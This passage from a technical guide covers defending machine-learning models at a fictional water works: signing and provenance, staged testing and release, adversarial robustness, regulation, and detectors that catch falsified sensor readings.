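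Staff should verify the model when it enters the registry, when they copy it into the plant, and each time the server or edge device (a small computer near the machine) loads it. If the plant can run only one check, it should be the one at load, because that covers every earlier stage. The earlier checks find problems sooner, perhaps weeks before the maintenance shutdown when staff planned to install the model, and they narrow down where the change happened.

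When loading the model, the program should read the files into memory, hash that copy and build the model from it. Otherwise, an intruder could swap the files between the check and their use. An intruder with full control of the device could also replace the verifier or the public key, so both belong in storage that the dosing software cannot write to.

The verifier needs security updates like any other software. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* describes a flaw that could make Cosign, a popular verification tool, accept a file whose supporting log entry referred to something else. OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026) dates the notice to January 2026.

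### A changed weight at the works

Suppose version 6 of the dosing model is running and the works has approved version 7. An intruder changes a few of version 7's weights on its way from the registry to the server, so that the model recommends less coagulant when the river is muddy. At the next maintenance window, the loader hashes the version 7 files. The hashes of the sensor list, the rescaling file and the dose limits match the signed list, but the hash of the weights file does not. The loader rejects version 7, logs the mismatch and alerts the staff. Version 6 stays in memory, and the operator still receives a recommendation every 30 seconds.

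If the server restarts, the loader checks its stored copy of version 6 in the same way. If that check also fails, no trusted model remains and the operators have to set the dose without one.

A failing disk or an interrupted copy would cause the same rejection as tampering by an intruder, and probably will more often. Staff should save the rejected file before replacing it with a new copy, because it is the only evidence of what changed.

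The loader must also guard against old versions of the model, because their signatures are still valid. An intruder could reinstall one, or an engineer could do so by mistake. The plant can prevent this by putting a version number in the signed files and having the loader refuse any model with a lower number than the current one, unless a named person authorises the rollback.

### The tools, and networks without internet access

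OpenSSF released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025 and formalised the OMS format that June. Version 1.1 added support for hardware keys around October. In July 2026, OpenSSF said version 1.2 was due soon. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and the model-sharing site Kaggle now signs models at upload. Frameworks such as PyTorch do not yet verify signatures when they load a model, so a plant has to add that step to its own loading program. The tool is written in Python, but other developers can implement the format in languages that suit small devices, such as C++ or Rust.

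OMS works with a company's own keys and certificates, but its developers recommend Sigstore, an open-source system in which signers don't have to protect a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. The training pipeline proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, where entries can be added but not removed unnoticed. The signer stores proof of the log entry with the model, so anyone can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired.

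A file signed this way can be verified without a connection, although signing requires one. GitHub's *Verify attestations offline* describes the procedure for Sigstore signatures on ordinary software. Staff carry the verification tool, the file, its signature bundle and a file of trusted keys into the isolated network. The trusted-key file has no expiry date, so if Sigstore withdraws a key, the isolated network will continue to accept it until someone brings in a fresh copy. GitHub advises bringing one in with every import, which at the works would mean once a month.

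A company can also run its own Sigstore inside the isolated network. SUSE's *Configuring PolicyServers to use a private Sigstore instance* lists the four services this requires: a certificate authority, a transparency log, a timestamp service and a log of certificates. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned transparency log that costs less to run. Even so, a plant that signs about 15 models a year would probably do better with its own signing key and a copy of the public key on each server, though a company with dozens of plants might find a private Sigstore worthwhile.

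### Keys and insiders

A valid signature proves that the files are identical to those that someone with the private key signed, but not that the model is accurate or that its training data was genuine. If an intruder falsifies data in the plant's historian in March, and the plant trains a model on that data and signs it in June, the poisoned model will pass every signature check from the registry to the server.

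The proof also depends on protecting the private key. If the key is in a file on the training machine, anyone who takes over that machine can sign anything. The *model-signing 1.1.1* package supports hardware devices that hold the key and produce signatures without releasing it. A thief then can't copy the key, but malware on a computer with the device plugged in may still be able to request a signature. The plant should plug in the device only to sign, on a computer used for nothing else.

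Someone authorized to sign model files can sign a tampered one without stealing a key. One remedy is to have the loader require two signatures, one from the training pipeline and one from a process engineer who has reviewed the test results, so that neither can release a model alone.

Another remedy is to monitor the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts software publishers when someone signs under their identity, so they can spot signatures they did not make. This works at the plant only if the loader rejects signatures missing from the log and the person reading the log is not one of the signers.

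Sabotage can also happen before signing. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which training resumes. Signing the finished model would not have prevented this, because the model would already have been damaged when it was signed.

### Records of how a model came about

Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature cannot verify everything about a model, and proposed adding provenance, a signed record of how the model was built. For the dosing model, the record would list the dataset's hash, the training code, the settings, the machine and the previous version. A gate can then reject any model whose dataset hash is not on the process engineer's approved list.

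If technicians discover in August that a cloudiness probe read low for three weeks in spring, they can also use provenance records to find which versions of the dosing model and the detector were trained on data from those weeks. OpenSSF wants to automate such searches with GUAC, a tool that maps how pieces of software depend on one another. Currently, though, each OMS signature file holds only one statement, so a model with a long history could accumulate dozens of files. Version 2 is meant to merge them. In July 2026 the developers were still debating the design, partly because one proposal would let somebody delete a line, such as the record of a failed test.

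An ordinary provenance record is also vulnerable because the training machine writes it. An intruder who controls the machine can make it record the approved dataset while training the model on a different one.

Atlas (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs each stage of the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter and that can prove which software it is running. Atlas hashes everything that enters and leaves the stage, then signs a record of the hashes with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so the records form a chain from the prepared data to the deployed model, and a transparency log stores them all. A verifier first checks who signed the artifact and whether its hash is correct, then whether the expected software ran, and finally as much of the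 chain as its policy requires.

The Intel Labs team built a prototype on Intel hardware and tested it while adapting two existing language models, BERT and a BGE reranker. Training took less than 8% longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and they don't show what Atlas would cost in a plant. Most of the extra time went into producing the records, so the percentage increase might be larger for a dosing model that trains in a few minutes, though it would hardly matter for a monthly job. The bigger obstacles for a plant are buying suitable hardware and maintaining the system. Support for graphics processors was also incomplete.

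Atlas makes it hard to lie about what happened inside the pipeline but, like a signature, cannot vouch for the readings that went in.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of an SBOM for AI, in seven groups: the SBOM's own metadata, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. These add to the general elements for all software, which CISA and its partners updated in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

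Some of the entries are easy to check and others rest on trust. Here is how a few might look for the dosing model.

| Entry | What the works would write | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The hash of the weights file | Hash the installed file and compare |
| Model lineage | Version 7, retrained from version 6 | Compare with the signed provenance record |
| Dataset hash | The hash of the cleaned historian data | Hash the stored copy, if the works kept one |
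| Dataset provenance | Export dates, cleaning steps and dropped periods | Rerun the cleaning on the raw export |
| Software dependencies | The machine-learning framework and its version | Run a scanner that looks up known flaws |
| Known limitations | Little training data from severe storms | Ask the engineers and test the model |

The G7 SBOM elements are voluntary, and no inspector checks compliance. The SBOM's author signs it, but may not be the company that made the model, and may enter "unknown" for a hash when the model file is inaccessible. The buyer therefore has to do the checking. The working group warns that an SBOM is not enough unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

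The group considered a separate entry for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, partly because jurisdictions may treat the matter differently. This omission matters a good deal for plants because an SBOM could meet the minimum without stating plainly whether a model advises the operator or writes setpoints to a PLC. A plant should also ask for that information.

### Models inside vendors' equipment

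The works trained its own model, so it can hash, sign and trace the file. Many plants will instead get models inside equipment they buy, such as a pump controller that predicts its own failures. CISA notes that some devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The owner usually cannot inspect the model or its training data.

If the vendor signs its updates, the signature can show that an update came from the vendor unaltered. It does not show whether the update contains a new model, or whether that model suits this plant's pumps. If an intruder obtains the vendor's signing key, the signature offers no protection, and the same malicious update could reach every customer.

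Owners have the most leverage before they sign the contract. CISA advises them to require an SBOM, details of the AI features, the location where the vendor hosts the models, and notice if the vendor learns that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Owners should also ask whether the equipment can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and insist on being able to switch off AI features themselves. A clause requiring notice of every model change, with the old and new hashes, would also be sensible. A small water works may have little power to negotiate such terms alone, but utilities that buy together could have more.

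After installation, the owner can still hold back automatic updates and test each one on a spare unit, if the contract and budget allow it. The owner can also compare the device's output with a sensor that the vendor does not control, such as a separate vibration sensor for the pump controller. If the plant can neither inspect a model, switch it off, nor check its output against another source, it should not use that model for important decisions.

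## Testing a model and releasing it into a running plant

Signature checks keep unapproved models out of the plant, but the works still has to decide which versions to approve. It can test them in stages, first on old recordings, where a failure wastes an hour of computing, and later on live water, where a failure can send cloudy water towards the town.

Suppose version 6 of the dosing model is running and version 7 is the candidate. The limits in the table are invented. A real plant would agree its own before the first test, because people may be tempted to relax a limit once a promising model has missed it.

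| Stage | What happens | What fails version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | It recommends doses for recorded months that it has not seen | It does worse than version 6 overall, or clearly worse in storms |
| Corrupted inputs | Engineers feed it faulty and falsified readings | One bad sensor moves the dose by more than 15% |
| Trial hardware | It runs on a spare server wired to a simulated or spare PLC | An answer takes longer than 5 seconds, or a restart leaves an old dose on the screen |
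| Shadow mode | It reads live data, but nobody uses its output | It differs from the operator's dose by more than 20% and the process engineer cannot see why |
| Limited release | Operators see its advice on day shifts, held within 10% of version 6's dose | The treated water gets cloudier, or operators reject more than one recommendation in five |
| Full release | It advises at all hours, within the normal dose limits | Any limit from the earlier stages, checked weekly |
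| Rollback | Staff restore version 6, at any point after limited release begins | The restoration takes more than 10 minutes (this fails the release plan rather than the model) |

### Backtesting without peeking

A backtest should use data recorded after all of the model's training data. Splitting the rows at random breaks this rule and can test the model on near-copies of its training data, since a reading taken at 14:00:30 is nearly the same as one taken at 14:00:00.

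In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026) studied an underwater vehicle that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. They trained a model on the cables buried so far and tested it on the next one, using only past cables to compute the averages that rescale the sensor readings. The model warned of harmful load peaks up to three minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

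They also replayed the model's advice against recorded campaigns and estimated that it would have cut unproductive time by 11%. That figure is a forecast, since a recording can't show how the seabed would have responded to a different speed. The dosing model has the same problem. If version 7 recommends 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre where the operator chose 40, the historian has no record of how the water would have responded to 30. Engineers can look for similar days when an operator did choose about 30, but there may be few of them.

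Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose storms make up 2% of the test rows, and version 6's typical error is the same in all weather. If version 7's errors are 3% smaller in ordinary weather and 50% larger in storms, its average error is still about 2% smaller, so it would pass a gate based only on the average. The works should therefore score storms, cold spells and sensor maintenance separately.

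### Readings that are wrong on purpose

Recorded history contains few faults and probably no attacks, so engineers have to make some. The faults are easy to invent: a frozen probe, a missing value, a cloudiness reading 20% too low, two sensors swapped after maintenance. For attacks, they can search for the falsified readings that do the most damage. If *x* is the set of 40 readings and *f*(*x*) is the recommended dose, the search looks for the change *δ* that makes the following as large as possible:

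|*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)|

Without limits on *δ*, the search returns unrealistic readings, such as a river that warms by 15 degrees in 30 seconds. The engineers should limit how many sensors the attacker controls, keep every value within its instrument's range, cap how fast it can change, and require related readings to agree. For example, if a tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, takes in 100 cubic metres an hour and lets out 80, its level must rise by 0.4 metres an hour. The test therefore discards any falsified readings that show a flat level with these flows.

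Limits that are too strict make the model look safer than it is. An attacker who controls both flow meters and the level sensor can falsify all three consistently. I would not trust a single pass or fail result, so the works should repeat the search with one, two, five and ten falsified sensors to see how quickly the dose error grows.

### What hardening a model costs

Engineers can also train a model to resist altered inputs. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes security work at every stage of a machine-learning pipeline and tests part of it on a model that detects pedestrians in street photographs. Its policy includes a release gate that requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under two standard attacks. One attack, FGSM, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The other, DeepFool, looks for the smallest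 change that produces a wrong answer.

The team combined four defences: mixing patches of different training images, stopping training early, training on altered images, and a final refining step called distillation. They scored each model by its miss rate, the share of pedestrians it failed to find, averaged over nine tolerance levels for false detections.

| Condition | Miss rate, undefended | Miss rate, defended |
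|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training labels (10%) | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences increase misses by 1.5 percentage points when nobody is attacking and reduce them by about 21 points under FGSM. They reduce average misses only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. Attacks on a plant's model are surely much rarer than that, so the case for hardening depends on how much worse a deliberate failure would be than an ordinary one. For example, an attacker could time a failure of the dosing model for the day of a storm.

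Stronger protection also raises the miss rate and takes more computation. In separate training runs, the miss rate was 11.3% with no defence, 16.35% with moderate adversarial training and 23.65% with a stronger setting, which also needed 450 passes through the data instead of 290. Answers took 47 milliseconds instead of 39, a delay that would matter only to a model in a fast control loop. Storing the weights with fewer digits cut the slowdown to 8% and kept 94% of the robustness. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor time.

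These experiments tested only the four defences, so they are no evidence that the rest of the framework, such as its eight specialised roles, approval rules and staged deployment, makes a pipeline safer. Training on altered images with early stopping sometimes matched or beat the full combination. Zhang and colleagues warn that their settings would be wrong, or even counterproductive, in other fields. A plant can use the same gate, but it has to define "performance" first and then find its own numbers. The definition matters because the defended model keeps more than 80% of its normal detection rate under FGSM, but its miss rate is 50% higher than the undefended model's was without an attack.

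### From a spare server to the control room

CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, where a rough imitation of the plant lets engineers try many versions quickly. They can then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only after that to production. A simulated PLC is enough to check data formats and response times, but it won't show how a worn dosing pump responds to many small changes. That test needs a real pump. CISA also warns against exposing production data in test environments. At the works, a poorly protected test bench could give an intruder a year of historian records.

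In shadow mode, version 7 receives the same live readings as version 6, and the server records its recommendations without displaying them, so they cannot affect the water. This is the first test with the plant's current sensors, network delays and missing values. It can also reveal software mistakes, such as sensor readings that arrive in different units from those in the training data. Like a backtest, though, it can't show how the water would have responded to doses nobody used.

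A month of shadow mode produces 86,400 recommendations, but readings taken 30 seconds apart are nearly identical, so they cover far fewer separate situations. If the month includes ten storms and version 7 does well in all of them, the works can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 26% of storms, because a model with that failure rate would still get through ten independent storms 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it does well in all of 60 storms, the bound falls to about 5%. Shadow mode is therefore a good way to find crashes and wiring errors, but it gives weak evidence that the model handles rare weather. The works can extend it through the wet season, or accept the uncertainty and keep tight dose limits until enough storms have passed.

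During limited release, version 7's advice affects the water for the first time. The advice must stay within 10% of what version 6 would have recommended, and operators use it only when the process engineer is on site. The operators' rejections are useful evidence, but if they reject nothing, the works should find out whether they are still checking the advice.

### Going back a version

To make rollback quick, the server should keep version 6's whole folder, including its sensor list and rescaling figures. Combining version 6's weights with version 7's averages would produce a model that nobody has tested. Since the loader refuses older versions unless a named person authorises them, someone with that authority has to be reachable at night. Staff should also practise the rollback procedure.

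Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't always help. If version 7 gives bad advice because a probe is dirty, version 6 will probably do the same. If someone has falsified data in the historian, version 6 may have learned from the same data, and staff need the provenance records to find the last version trained before the tampering. Zhang and colleagues' policy calls for immediate rollback to the last verified version, and for "safe mode" models, prepared in advance, that prioritize security over performance. If no version is trustworthy, the plant has to run without the model.

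### Automatic gates in car-parts factories

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of these decisions. Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, has run it since 2023 in several automotive plants that process polymers. The system manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. In each pair, a process model predicts how a line will respond, and a control policy learns to choose machine settings by practising on the process model.

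The system works in seven stages:

1. It extracts sensor data and checks whether the data is fit for training.
2. It trains several process models of different designs.
3. It backtests them on held-out production runs and keeps the best. If none passes, it selects new data and tries once more.
4. It trains several control policies against the winning process model.
5. It backtests the policies and keeps the best.
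6. It deploys the winner to a controller beside the line.
7. Every week, it checks each plant's models for drift, equipment changes and new data, and starts again where necessary.

The data check in stage 1 compares the range that each product measurement is allowed to take, from *L* to *U*, with the range that holds the middle half of the recorded values, from *Q*₂₅ to *Q*₇₅:

*η* = (length of the overlap between the two ranges) ÷ (*U* − *L*)

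Suppose a plastic must leave the machine at 190 to 210 °C. If the middle half of the readings runs from 196 to 204, *η* is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. If it runs from 199.5 to 200.5, *η* is only 0.05, and the policy would have too little data on what happens near the limits. If it runs from 212 to 220, *η* is 0. A value near 1 means that about half the readings were at or beyond the limits. The system accepts a data package only if *η* falls between a minimum and a maximum for every measurement, at least 20% of the samples survive outlier removal, and the package holds at least 1,000 samples. These checks reject 8–12% of packages.

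A new model must outperform the one in service and meet fixed minimum standards. Gu and colleagues report that 78% of retrained models passed backtesting. A conventional PID controller runs in parallel throughout and takes over if the policy is unavailable, out of range or overridden. This controller corrects a process according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

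Unusually, half the weight in scoring the policies goes to a penalty for departing from the settings that operators used, which the company calls an operator-trust term. The rest rewards simulated performance and process stability. When the company removed the term at one site for six months, operators overrode 23% of the deployed policies, even though these had met every accuracy and stability threshold. The trial covered 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the count was presumably three or four. With so few policies, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 50%. Gu and colleagues give no override rate for policies scored with the term, so the size of its effect is unknown.

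The measure of stability is *C*pk, the distance from the process average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. It averaged 2.63 without control, 3.05 under a tuned PID controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 under the learned policies. The uncontrolled figure comes from the process model's simulation, so the headline improvement of 28–45% over no control depends partly on how good that model is. The 10–25% gain over the PID controller is more relevant to a plant that already uses one. Manufacturers often ask for a *C*pk of about 1.33, and all of these averages are well above that.

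Liveline reports no safety incidents caused by the models. But it funded the project and employs every author, and the figures come from its internal dashboards and cover only one type of manufacturing.

The gates check quality and safety, but none checks for attacks. Falsified readings with a suitable spread would pass the data check. If the same falsified data reached the held-out runs, the backtest could favour the model that best fitted it. The trust term offers some accidental protection because it lowers the score of a poisoned policy that chooses odd settings, but an intruder who can rewrite the recorded settings can also change the reference. A plant that copies this design should add authenticated data sources, signed models and tests on falsified inputs.

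### Change control

Most plants handle change very differently from Liveline's weekly cycle. Under change control, someone describes the proposed change in writing, engineers assess what it could affect, and a named person approves it. Technicians then install it in a maintenance window, test it and update the plant's documents. Plants follow this procedure because small changes have caused serious accidents, often when a change that looked harmless in one part of a process disrupted another.

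Continuous deployment, the usual practice for web software, releases each new version automatically once it passes the tests. It works because a bad release affects a few users for a few minutes and engineers can reverse it. In a water treatment plant, reverting the software does not clean a tank that was underdosed. Having engineers review every release doesn't scale either. Liveline retrains about 3.2 times per product each quarter. If 200 model pairs each retrained at that rate, engineers would face about 640 change requests a quarter, or ten every working day, and would soon approve them without reading them.

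A workable compromise is to put the pipeline itself through change control, along with its gates, its dose limits and the range of conditions it covers. A retrained version with the same inputs, design and limits then counts as routine maintenance, which fits the advice of Schindler and colleagues to build model updates into existing maintenance. Adding a sensor, replacing the decision trees with a neural network, or letting the model write setpoints would need a full review. Rollback should be approved in advance so that the night shift doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

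This arrangement makes the pipeline's settings a target, because an intruder who loosens the 15% limit on sensor faults affects every later version without changing a model directly. The gate thresholds therefore need the same signatures and access controls as the models.

### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. A plant must follow it only where a law, regulator or contract requires it. The series does not set out tests for learned models, so engineers have to apply its general requirements to these models.

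Before the first release, Part 3-2 requires the owner to divide the plant into zones with similar security needs, identify the conduits that connect them, and set a target security level for each. The link that carries a new model from the registry to the level 3 server is a conduit, so it has to be assessed. Part 3-3 gives the technical requirements for each security level. Among these, software integrity corresponds to signature checks, user permissions to control over who can release a model, and backup and recovery to rollback.

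Part 2-1 covers the owner's security programme, including its inventory and change control. Part 2-3 covers patches, and its approach of testing an update before installing it suits a retrained model well. If an outside firm retrains the model, Part 2-4 applies to that firm's work. Parts 4-1 and 4-2 cover vendors' development practices and products.

The security levels run from 1, for casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for attackers with extensive resources. Level 2 assumes an attacker with general skills, and level 3 assumes one who knows industrial systems. AI weakens that distinction, as the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility showed. A plant that chose level 2 because few attackers understand its equipment has reason to reconsider.

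### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, but the most relevant ones here have not yet taken effect. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions must state the accuracy figures, and systems should withstand errors and faults. The cybersecurity duty covers poisoned data and models, adversarial inputs and breaches of confidentiality.

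The article also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn in service. The dosing model would be in such a loop if operators followed its advice, the historian recorded their doses, and the next version trained on those records. After a few years, the model would be learning mostly from its own recommendations. The works can limit this by marking which doses followed a recommendation and keeping older, independent records in the training set.

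Article 15 gives no numerical thresholds, so a plant has to justify its own. The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes documented error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Saved results from the release gates would supply much of this.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely to optimise performance or automate work does not count, unless its failure would endanger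 health and safety.

The dosing model is close to that boundary. It advises an operator, and according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude critical-infrastructure systems that merely inform or optimise. But badly dosed water can make people ill. The model probably falls outside the high-risk category if it only advises and the works has independent clarity alarms, though the argument for high-risk status is much stronger if it sets the dose itself. The draft guidelines also exclude systems meant exclusively for cybersecurity, so a detector that only alerts security staff would probably be exempt, while one that shuts off a pump to protect people might not be.

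The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The stated reasons were late technical standards and late national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only the high-risk chapter, so other duties keep their own dates.

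The amendment took machinery with built-in AI out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk products that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

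A high-risk system already in service before its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Routine retraining on the same design probably doesn't end the exemption, though the regulation is unclear on this. Rebuilding the model with a different design might end it, so a plant has a reason to delay a redesign that would make the model more secure.

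## How detectors judge inputs while the model runs

A deployed model produces an answer from whatever readings it receives. If a cable fails and half of the 40 sensors report zero, the dosing model still shows a dose on the operator's screen, with no error message. In *ML-On-Rails*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2024) call this silent failure and put a series of checks in front of the model. The software first checks that the input has the right form, then looks for signs that someone altered it to mislead the model, then tests whether it is unlike the training data. If a check fails, the software withholds the prediction and returns an error naming that check. Their case study is a health app, but a plant can use the same arrangement and run the checks that need the least computation first.

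Suppose a storm has reached the fictional water works. At 14:00:30 the server receives readings of river flow well above average and cloudiness well below average. This combination is odd because rivers in flood are usually muddy. If the cloudiness reading is wrong, the dosing model will recommend too little coagulant. The table follows these readings through seven checks.

| Check | What the software compares | Result for the storm reading |
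|---|---|---|
| Format | The message with the expected 40 numbers, units and timestamp | Pass |
| Range | Each value with its instrument's limits and the usual values for the season | Pass |
| Rate of change | Each value with the ones before it | Pass, because the cloudiness has barely moved |
| Physical balance | Flows with tank levels, and valve positions with flows | Pass, because those readings are genuine |
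| Statistical distance | The combination of values with past combinations | Alarm |
| Learned reconstruction | The values with those a neural network expects | Probably an alarm |
| The model's uncertainty | The doses that several versions of the model recommend | Depends on the model |

### Format, range and rate of change

The format check applies the schema tests used on the training data to live inputs, and also checks the age of each reading. If a feed stops and the server keeps the last values it received, the plant looks unusually steady, so the software should reject any reading with an old timestamp.

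The US Integrated Ocean Observing System publishes a manual of real-time tests for ocean sensors, which have many of the same problems as river probes. The manual (IOOS, 2018) requires a syntax test and a gross range test. It strongly recommends tests for spikes, fast changes and flat lines, as well as a climatology test, which compares a value with what is normal for the season. It only suggests a test that uses several variables together.

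A spike is a value that differs from its neighbours on both sides, so the software cannot confirm one until the next reading arrives. Limits on the rate of change can be calculated from the equipment's size and capacity. For example, if a tank has a floor area of 50 square metres and its inlet can supply at most 100 cubic metres an hour, the level cannot rise by more than 2 metres an hour, or about 1.7 centimetres between readings taken 30 seconds apart.

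PLCs can run checks like these too. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance rejects the assumption that PLCs don't need secure coding practices such as input validation. Dark Reading's *New Top 20 Secure-Coding List Positions PLCs as Plant 'Bodyguards'* reproduces a list of 20 such practices, including checking that inputs are physically plausible, validating timers and counters, and checking operator-entered values in the PLC as well as on the screen. An intruder who changes a timer or setpoint can upset the process without falsifying any sensor, so those values need range checks too.

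### Physical balance

If 100 cubic metres an hour flow into the same tank and 80 flow out, its level must rise by 0.4 metres an hour, or 3.3 millimetres between two readings. A level sensor accurate to 5 millimetres can't show from one pair of readings whether the tank is filling. But if the reading hasn't changed after an hour, it is 40 centimetres too low.

Balance checks therefore need to gather evidence over time. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, built a detector from four kinds of rule: inflow must match the change in tank level, an open valve must produce flow, each sensor must stay within its range, and values must not change too fast. At each step the detector takes the worst violation, and it records how long violations last and which parts of the process they involve. Without this memory, the detector caught no attacks in either of two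 public datasets. The comparison may have put the version without memory at a disadvantage, since later processing discards alarms shorter than five to eight steps, but the tank arithmetic suggests the same conclusion.

Engineers have to write these rules by hand. Kampourakis and colleagues argue that the work grows with the number of equipment types, not the number of sensors, because one rule for a valve and a tank applies to every valve and tank in the plant. Much of the information engineers need to write the rules is already in piping diagrams, PLC code and alarm settings.

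Rules can also link separate parts of a plant. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used a mathematical model of two connected stages of a water treatment system to detect attacks downstream of where they happened. To avoid detection, an intruder who controls one stage then has to falsify the next stage's readings too. These rules don't help with the storm reading, though, because no law of physics fixes how muddy a river must be at a given flow.

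### Statistical distance

Past data shows how muddy the river usually is at a given flow. To compare sensors with different units, engineers standardise each value by subtracting the sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically fall from that average. A value of +2 is two standard deviations above average. Suppose the storm reading is +2 for flow and −2 for cloudiness. With a limit of 3 on each sensor, both values pass.

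Suppose also that flow and cloudiness have a correlation of 0.9 in normal running, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Hotelling's T-squared measures how far a reading is from the average while allowing for such correlations:

T² = zᵀ R⁻¹ z

Here *z* is the list of standardised values and *R* is the table of correlations between sensors. For two sensors with correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes:

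T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The reading (+2, −2), with high flow and clear water, scores (4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19, or 80. An ordinary storm, with high flow and muddy water, gives (+2, +2) and scores (4 − 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19, or 4.2. If normal readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, only one in a thousand scores above 13.8. With that cutoff, the detector accepts the ordinary storm and flags the reading with clear water, even though the individual values in both readings are equally far from average.

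River cloudiness is usually low and occasionally very high, so it does not follow a bell curve. The works should therefore take its limits from its own records. *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* (Ma, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting each limit at the score that only a small, chosen share of fault-free readings exceeds.

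With all 40 sensors, T² has another problem. Two probes in the same pipe give almost identical values, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, and a harmless difference between them can produce an enormous score. Principal component analysis (PCA) avoids this by finding a few combinations of sensors, called components, that account for most of the variation. The detector computes T² from the components it keeps and measures separately how badly those components rebuild the original reading. The second score is the squared prediction error, or SPE:

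T² = Σ tⱼ² ÷ λⱼ

SPE = Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²

In these formulas, *tⱼ* is the reading's value on component *j*, *λⱼ* is that component's normal variance, and *ẑᵢ* is the rebuilt value of sensor *i*.

A plant needs both SPE and T² because each can miss an unusual reading that the other flags. In the two-sensor example, the first component is the shared rise and fall of flow and cloudiness, which carries 95% of the variation. If the detector keeps only that component, it rebuilds (+2, −2) as (0, 0). The SPE is 4 + 4 = 8, far above its 99.9% limit of about 1.1, while T² is zero. For an extreme flood at (+5, +5), the component rebuilds the reading perfectly, so the SPE is zero, but T² is 26 against a limit of 10.8.

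The rebuilt reading is off by 2 on each sensor, so operators cannot tell from the SPE whether the flow meter or the cloudiness probe is at fault. A third instrument that also responds to storms, such as a rain gauge, would usually show which one is faulty.

### Forecasts, and small errors that add up

A detector can also forecast the next value from recent ones and compute the residual, which is the difference between the forecast and the value that arrives. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, describe the two usual kinds of forecaster. An autoregressive model predicts a sensor's next value as a weighted sum of its own past values. A state-space model also uses the commands sent to pumps and valves. The state-space model did better in their tests, and one reason is probably that an autoregressive forecast depends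 only on the sensor it checks, so it follows a false signal that changes slowly.

A very simple forecaster was tried on the acid-dosing stage of a room-sized water treatment testbed. The PLC turns an acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. The forecaster predicted that the pH would fall by 0.1 at each step once the pump had been on for 35 steps, and rise by 0.1 at each step once it had been off for 20.

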